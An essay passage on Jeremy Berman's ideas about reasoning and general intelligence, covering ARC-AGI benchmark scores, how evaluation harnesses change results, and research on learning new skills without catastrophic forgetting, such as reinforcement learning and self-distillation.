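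The interview also covers Turing machines, simple abstract computers that can run any program, given enough time and memory. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, however hard the problem is. But it can write down intermediate results and read them back, so it can work longer on harder problems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that, with enough written steps, models of this general type can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

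This proof shows what a network could do with the right weights, but training may never find them. A machine-written summary of the Machine Learning Street Talk interview quotes an unnamed speaker as saying that gradient descent doesn't find the algorithms that would let a network behave like a Turing machine. In the falling puzzle, a network could learn separate tricks for falls of one, two and three rows and then fail on a fall of 20, while a program with a loop would handle any height.

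According to the same summary, Berman accepts that current models fall short but argues that neural networks can represent symbolic systems, so they may be enough by themselves. In his 2025 post, he argues that reasoning can be part of what a network learns, so nobody needs to get the network to work outside its training distribution.

Later models have made the two positions harder to tell apart. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated ARC-AGI-3 games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra went further and devised its own notation. ARC Prize found that its notes recorded the state of a game in a compact code, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Berman can point out that a neural network produced this notation, and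 Chollet can reply that the network succeeded by writing something close to a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably say that the network had learned to implement a symbolic system.

### Memory and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

Astra's results show that models can also fail because of the harness they run in. On the hidden games, Astra scored at most 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, the provider adapter. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and each model must choose what to keep in its notes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises a long history instead of dropping its oldest part.

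OpenAI had found the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also lost its earliest moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

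That casts some doubt on the earlier review of failures. GPT-5.5's official score also came from the standard harness, and a model that has lost the reasoning behind a theory may well drop the theory. Some of the apparent inability to commit to an idea could have been due to lost memory.

Chollet accepted the new settings. He allowed general features that any customer can use, provided that the settings and cost are clear, but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The table combines official scores from ARC Prize's running list, *Results*, with the standard-harness scores for the newer models that were published with the 2026 competition results.

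| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The version 2 scores for the OpenAI models are listed by model family, so they may not all be Astra's. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra's best score is higher, so the choice of harness can change which model looks better.

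The harness also affects Astra's score more than its reasoning setting does. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even when the setting was "none". Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so a fuller record of the game probably explains much of the gain.

Other harnesses help the model read the screen. In Schema, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track, and then writes a program for how they change. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present these as two separate problems. Their headline scores cover both together, and they used a stronger model or setting to replay any game that scored below 80, so the scores don't show how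 much of the result came from better perception.

### What the scores imply for dead reasoning zones

Astra's weights are the same in both harnesses, so a region of bad logic in those weights can't by itself explain the 37-point gap. Most people would also do badly at a game if they forgot their thoughts after every move. But lost memory doesn't explain the failures Berman saw in 2025, because his models were given the whole puzzle and could reason about it at length without interruption.

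For those grid puzzles, the stronger evidence is how quickly the failures disappeared. Grok-4 scored 16% on version 2 in 2025, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026. Systems small enough for the prize competition also improved. ARC Prize announced on 4 December that four teams had passed 85% in the 2026 contest. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

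If dead zones caused the 2025 failures, they were not a permanent feature of neural networks. Berman expected this, since he thought further training could bring reasoning fully into what models learn. But his idea fits almost any result, because it explains a failure as a dead zone and a later success as the result of training that filled it. To test the idea, someone would have to predict which unfamiliar tasks a model will fail before running the model on them.

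The rise in scores could also come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) links the performance of reasoning models to how well their training covers the relevant knowledge, and warns that this creates a new kind of contamination, in which a model can benefit from having seen many ARC-like puzzles even if it has never seen the hidden ones. In one case, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits by their ARC colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

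Some of the 2026 scores seem to come from narrow practice. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public version 2 leaderboard, higher than Berman's score with Grok-4. A model that small seems unlikely to have a general grasp of logic. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on version 2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, although the harness may account for part of that gap. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes its system's 87.22% on the public version 2 leaderboard to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single decisive component.

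The best models' results are harder to explain away. These models do well on both benchmarks, and ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience a player needs. With the adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is evidence that it learns efficiently within a game, regardless of any earlier practice. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It is developing a fourth version of the benchmark, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

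Even a perfect score does not show how a model reached its answers. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level happened to be passable without the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them. The second level required the real rule, and Opus kept applying its theory until the run failed.

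## How a system might learn new skills efficiently

Berman wants AI to learn things it can build on, unlike Claude Opus 4.7's teleporting theory. He argues that people can always teach a language model one more skill, but that AGI is the "meta-skill" of creating skills, which he says is reasoning. The distinction between having skills and being able to create them seems to come from Chollet, but equating skill creation with reasoning is Berman's own idea.

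If Berman is right, we can learn little about how close a model is to AGI from a long list of its abilities. A model trained separately on chess, tax law and chemistry has three skills, but a good reasoner could start with the basics of a fourth subject and work out much of the rest.

As a general account of learning, this leaves a lot out. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, points out in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that nobody can show a child which muscles to move to pronounce "Paris". Children find out by trying, and squirrels learn to reach bird feeders the same way. Reasoning may be the skill that matters for ARC puzzles, but it isn't the only way to learn something new.

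### Knowledge webs and knowledge trees

The interview contrasts two ways of organizing knowledge, as a web or as a tree. In a web, facts are linked by association, and pretraining on text is said to produce this structure. In a tree, each fact depends on more basic ones.

For example, the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1) ÷ 2. A student with only a web remembers this formula, and perhaps that the first 100 numbers add up to 5,050, but a student with a tree can rebuild it. The student can write the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row, then write them backwards underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101. The two rows count every number twice, so the sum of the first 100 numbers is 100 × 101 ÷ 2 = 5,050.

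Both students now have to add 5 + 8 + 11 + … + 62. The first student's remembered formula gives the wrong answer with either the number of terms (20, which gives 210) or the last term (62, which gives 1,953). The second student writes the list backwards again, finds that each of the 20 columns adds up to 67, and gets 20 × 67 ÷ 2 = 670. The second student can also see from the derivation where the trick stops working. For 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, the columns add up to 17, 10, 8, 10 and 17, so there is no single column total to multiply.

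Many facts, such as which regions an earthquake hit, can't be worked out from first principles, so a useful system would need a web as well as trees.

Berman and Scarfe arrive at three linked definitions. Reasoning is building trees, understanding is having them, and intelligence is the efficiency of building them. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills matches only part of this:

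| Term in the interview | Closest term in Chollet's definition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: efficiency of building trees | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Chollet specifies the costs, which are priors and experience; the interview's short definition leaves them open |
| Understanding: having trees | Skill on new cases | A learner can have the skill without a tree if practice covered every case |
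| Reasoning: building trees | None | Chollet scores what a learner achieves, whatever the process |

Chollet's formula gives Ben, the imaginary learner who needed thousands of falling puzzles, a score, though a low one. Under the interview's definitions he might have no understanding at all, and an examiner would have to look at how he reaches his answers to find out. The two accounts also treat existing knowledge differently. Once a student has learned the column trick, the next list is easier, but Chollet would count that head start as a prior, which would make the student more skilled but not more intelligent.

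### What Berman's own solver learns

Berman describes his solver to Roko's Basilisk as starting each puzzle from scratch, without the winning instruction or the failures from earlier puzzles. Pang's system, by contrast, kept a library of earlier programs.

Within a single puzzle, the solver does acquire a skill in Chollet's sense. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize treats each task as a small learning problem with its own skill. The solver is meant to learn from the examples, but this doesn't require retraining a model. It starts the falling puzzle with no rule for it and finishes the search with one that works on new grids. ARC Prize even writes that, from the standpoint of information theory, "refinement is intelligence".

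A sceptic could answer that Grok-4 had already learned about falling and stacking, so the search only identified which familiar ideas applied. Chollet's formula can't settle this without a measure of Grok-4's priors. It is clearer that the solver doesn't improve from one puzzle to the next, since the last of 120 puzzles is no easier for it than it would have been as the first. Any ability the system has to create new skills comes from Grok-4, and using the solver doesn't improve that ability. However, remembering earlier puzzles would help little on ARC, because every task follows a different logic.

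Frieder's agent for ARC-AGI-3 keeps more, saving confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files as it plays. The files remain available when the agent runs out of room in its context window, the text a model can take in at once. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Notes like these can't overwrite what the model knows, but the model has to find and reread them. Writing them also doesn't make the model a better reasoner, which would require putting the lessons into its weights.

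### Rewarding the derivation

One of the speakers argues that pretraining fills in a web, so researchers need new techniques and environments in which trees can grow from the ground up. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate because it can reward reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

But the reward usually depends only on the answer, so a model that remembers 5,050 gets the same reward as one that derives it. Trainers could vary the lists so that remembered totals fail, but the model might then learn a broader formula for evenly spaced numbers without knowing why it works. To reward the derivation itself, trainers need something that can judge it, which is the verifier problem Berman raised in 2024. Proof checkers do this in mathematics. Sutton notes that the permitted moves in mathematics and board games are known in advance, but that elsewhere a system must also learn how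 its world works.

Reinforcement learning also has to start from something the model already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain in *RL's Razor* that this training samples the model's own outputs and reweights them, so it learns from answers to which the original model already gave a non-negligible probability. If the model never tries writing the list backwards, rewards can't reinforce that approach.

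People also have to build the environments. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder at the company Oak Lab, makes this objection to synthetic training data, asking who would generate it if the labs' engineers all went on holiday. He and Sutton want agents to learn from their own experience because they think the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture.

### Learning without forgetting

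Training a network on something new changes the same weights that hold its existing knowledge, so it can suddenly lose some of that knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Two groups tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers.

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with imitation as ways to teach a model a new skill. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen 2.5, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new skill and older abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on older abilities stayed nearly flat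 with reinforcement learning but fell with imitation, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics.

Forgetting tracked how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x:

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

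Here y runs over the possible answers. The value is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the original model's usual answers become rare.

To study this with little computation, they used a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network is shown a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" 30% and "9" 20%. Training could change these to 61%, 37% and 2%, or to 2%, 96% and 2%. Both versions are right 98% of the time, but the first has a divergence of 0.30 from the starting probabilities and the second 1.72. Imitation can produce the second if the supplied label happens to be "8". Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so it tends to stay closer to where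 it started.

Divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much this small network forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. When the researchers trained the network to imitate the correct labels that changed it least, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from which answers the model learns, and a good enough set of examples can provide it too.

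In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The loss is the average fall on other tasks, so a negative number is a slight improvement.

| New task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
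|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained has just produced. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less, with about as little forgetting. Imitation also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. Contrary to *RL's Razor*, they found that divergence from the original model didn't always predict forgetting.

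Both studies support Berman's interest in reinforcement learning, but they used small models and mostly one new task at a time. A model can also keep its old skills without becoming better at creating new ones.

### A model as its own teacher

By early 2026 Berman had a more specific method in mind, called self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own reasoning traces. He singled it out when he told Roko's Basilisk that on-policy learning was a major reason for recent progress. Conversations about self-distillation had helped draw him to humans&.

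*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) describes one version, in which the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only a question, while the teacher also sees an expert's answer to it. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable each word of it is given the expert's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Afterwards, the student should no longer need the expert's answer.

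This depends on the teacher being good and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% when given the demonstrations. With the demonstrations, its answers diverged from the original model's by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the demonstrations directly. The researchers also trained one model on three skills in turn. It kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with imitation each skill faded as soon as training on the next began.

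They also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, which were too recent to be in its original training data. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after imitation. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after imitation. This is some evidence that the model could use the new facts in other contexts, though that is a much weaker ability than deriving one fact from another.

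The method that best preserved old abilities took about four times as long as imitation and didn't prevent all forgetting. It did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from seeing a demonstration, but beat imitation by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. It also struggled to turn a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does, which is the change Berman cares about most.

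The method still needs a source of new information, in this case an expert's answers. A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, instead gives the teacher feedback such as error messages, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026). Berman's solver already gives Grok-4 similar feedback by showing it which cells are wrong. Training on that feedback would let the model retain a correction after the puzzle is over.

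Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a more serious problem in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*: in mathematics, self-distillation sometimes shortened a model's reasoning and reduced its performance by up to 40%. A teacher that can see the solution expresses little doubt, so the student learns to sound sure without having the same information. On unfamiliar problems, the student then doesn't express the doubt that would have led it to try another approach. Berman's examples of confident but false descriptions of symmetrical objects illustrate why this matters on ARC.

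*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect extra forgetting too. The smallest change that brings a model to a given success rate keeps the relative probabilities of its correct answers the same, as the move from 50% and 30% to 61% and 37% nearly does. A teacher that favours one correct answer over another moves the student further than necessary. The argument depends on divergence predicting forgetting, a link that Chen and colleagues found unreliable.

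Berman told Roko's Basilisk that, as these methods improve, it is "quite plausible" that systems much closer to what people mean by general intelligence will appear within five to ten years. He was not predicting when general intelligence itself would arrive. At the time, he thought it was still easy to design tasks on which people beat AI.

### Changing the algorithm or freezing the parts

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but his cure needs a different learning algorithm. Each weight would have its own step size, which controls how far a new example can move it, and the network would learn these step sizes during training. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that needed to change. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, also keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network gradually loses the variety it starts with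 during ordinary training.

Sutton thinks a model whose weights are fixed after release isn't learning, however good its notes are. Javed accepts that the coding tool Cursor learns continually in a limited way, because it updates its autocomplete model with batches of data from many users. He wants a model that can learn from one person's stream of experience. But he doubts that anyone could simply switch an existing language model to the new algorithms, since the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge. Developers would have to train a new model from scratch. Sutton hopes to combine the parts of the method in the next couple of years, but it is still a research plan for models of this size.

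The interview also covers a modular approach, in which developers would freeze the expert layers that hold an established ability, train other parts for new abilities, and combine the parts as needed. This is compared to Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. Freezing is an extreme form of Sutton's idea, with the step size set to zero.

Freezing part of a model preserves what that part has learned, but the system still needs a way to choose which parts to use on an unfamiliar problem. If reasoning can't be separated from its subject, as Berman suspects, the reasoning in a frozen mathematics expert would stay confined to mathematics. Adding new parts can also change the whole model's behaviour even if the old weights stay the same. *RL's Razor* found that neither the size nor the number of weight changes consistently predicted forgetting.

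A simulation by Chen and colleagues offers some support for keeping abilities separate. They represented an old and a new task as two bell curves. A model with only one curve could learn the new task only by losing most of the old one, whichever training method they used. When the model had a separate curve for each task, reinforcement learning could move one and leave the other largely intact. The simulation doesn't show whether the parts of a large language model can be separated so neatly.

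### Invention and ARC-AGI-4

Towards the end of the interview, Berman and Scarfe discuss what a system would need in order to invent things, rather than only recombine patterns it has seen. Invention is hard to distinguish from recombination. Writing a list backwards and adding up columns are both ordinary steps, but the first person to combine them to sum a series found something new.

Javed says current systems entirely lack the ability to form new abstractions, learn how the world behaves in terms of them, and plan with them. Recent results in mathematics make that hard to accept without qualification. ARC Prize points to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It concludes that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once they are stated formally. The harder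 test of invention would then be to find the problem, or the concepts needed to state it.

Berman's evolutionary method doesn't do this, because its fitness score needs a known target. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book Berman recommends, Kenneth Stanley argues that chasing a fixed objective can lead a search away from discoveries, since the steps towards them often look nothing like the goal. For example, the people who bred the Picbreeder skull had no target picture.

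ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger, who describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation, have sketched how their symbolic system might be extended to it. Scoring will be difficult because an answer key, which works for the grid puzzles, contains only ideas its author has already had. A test could instead measure what an idea achieves, such as a faster program or a shorter proof, but its designers would still choose the problem and the measure of success.
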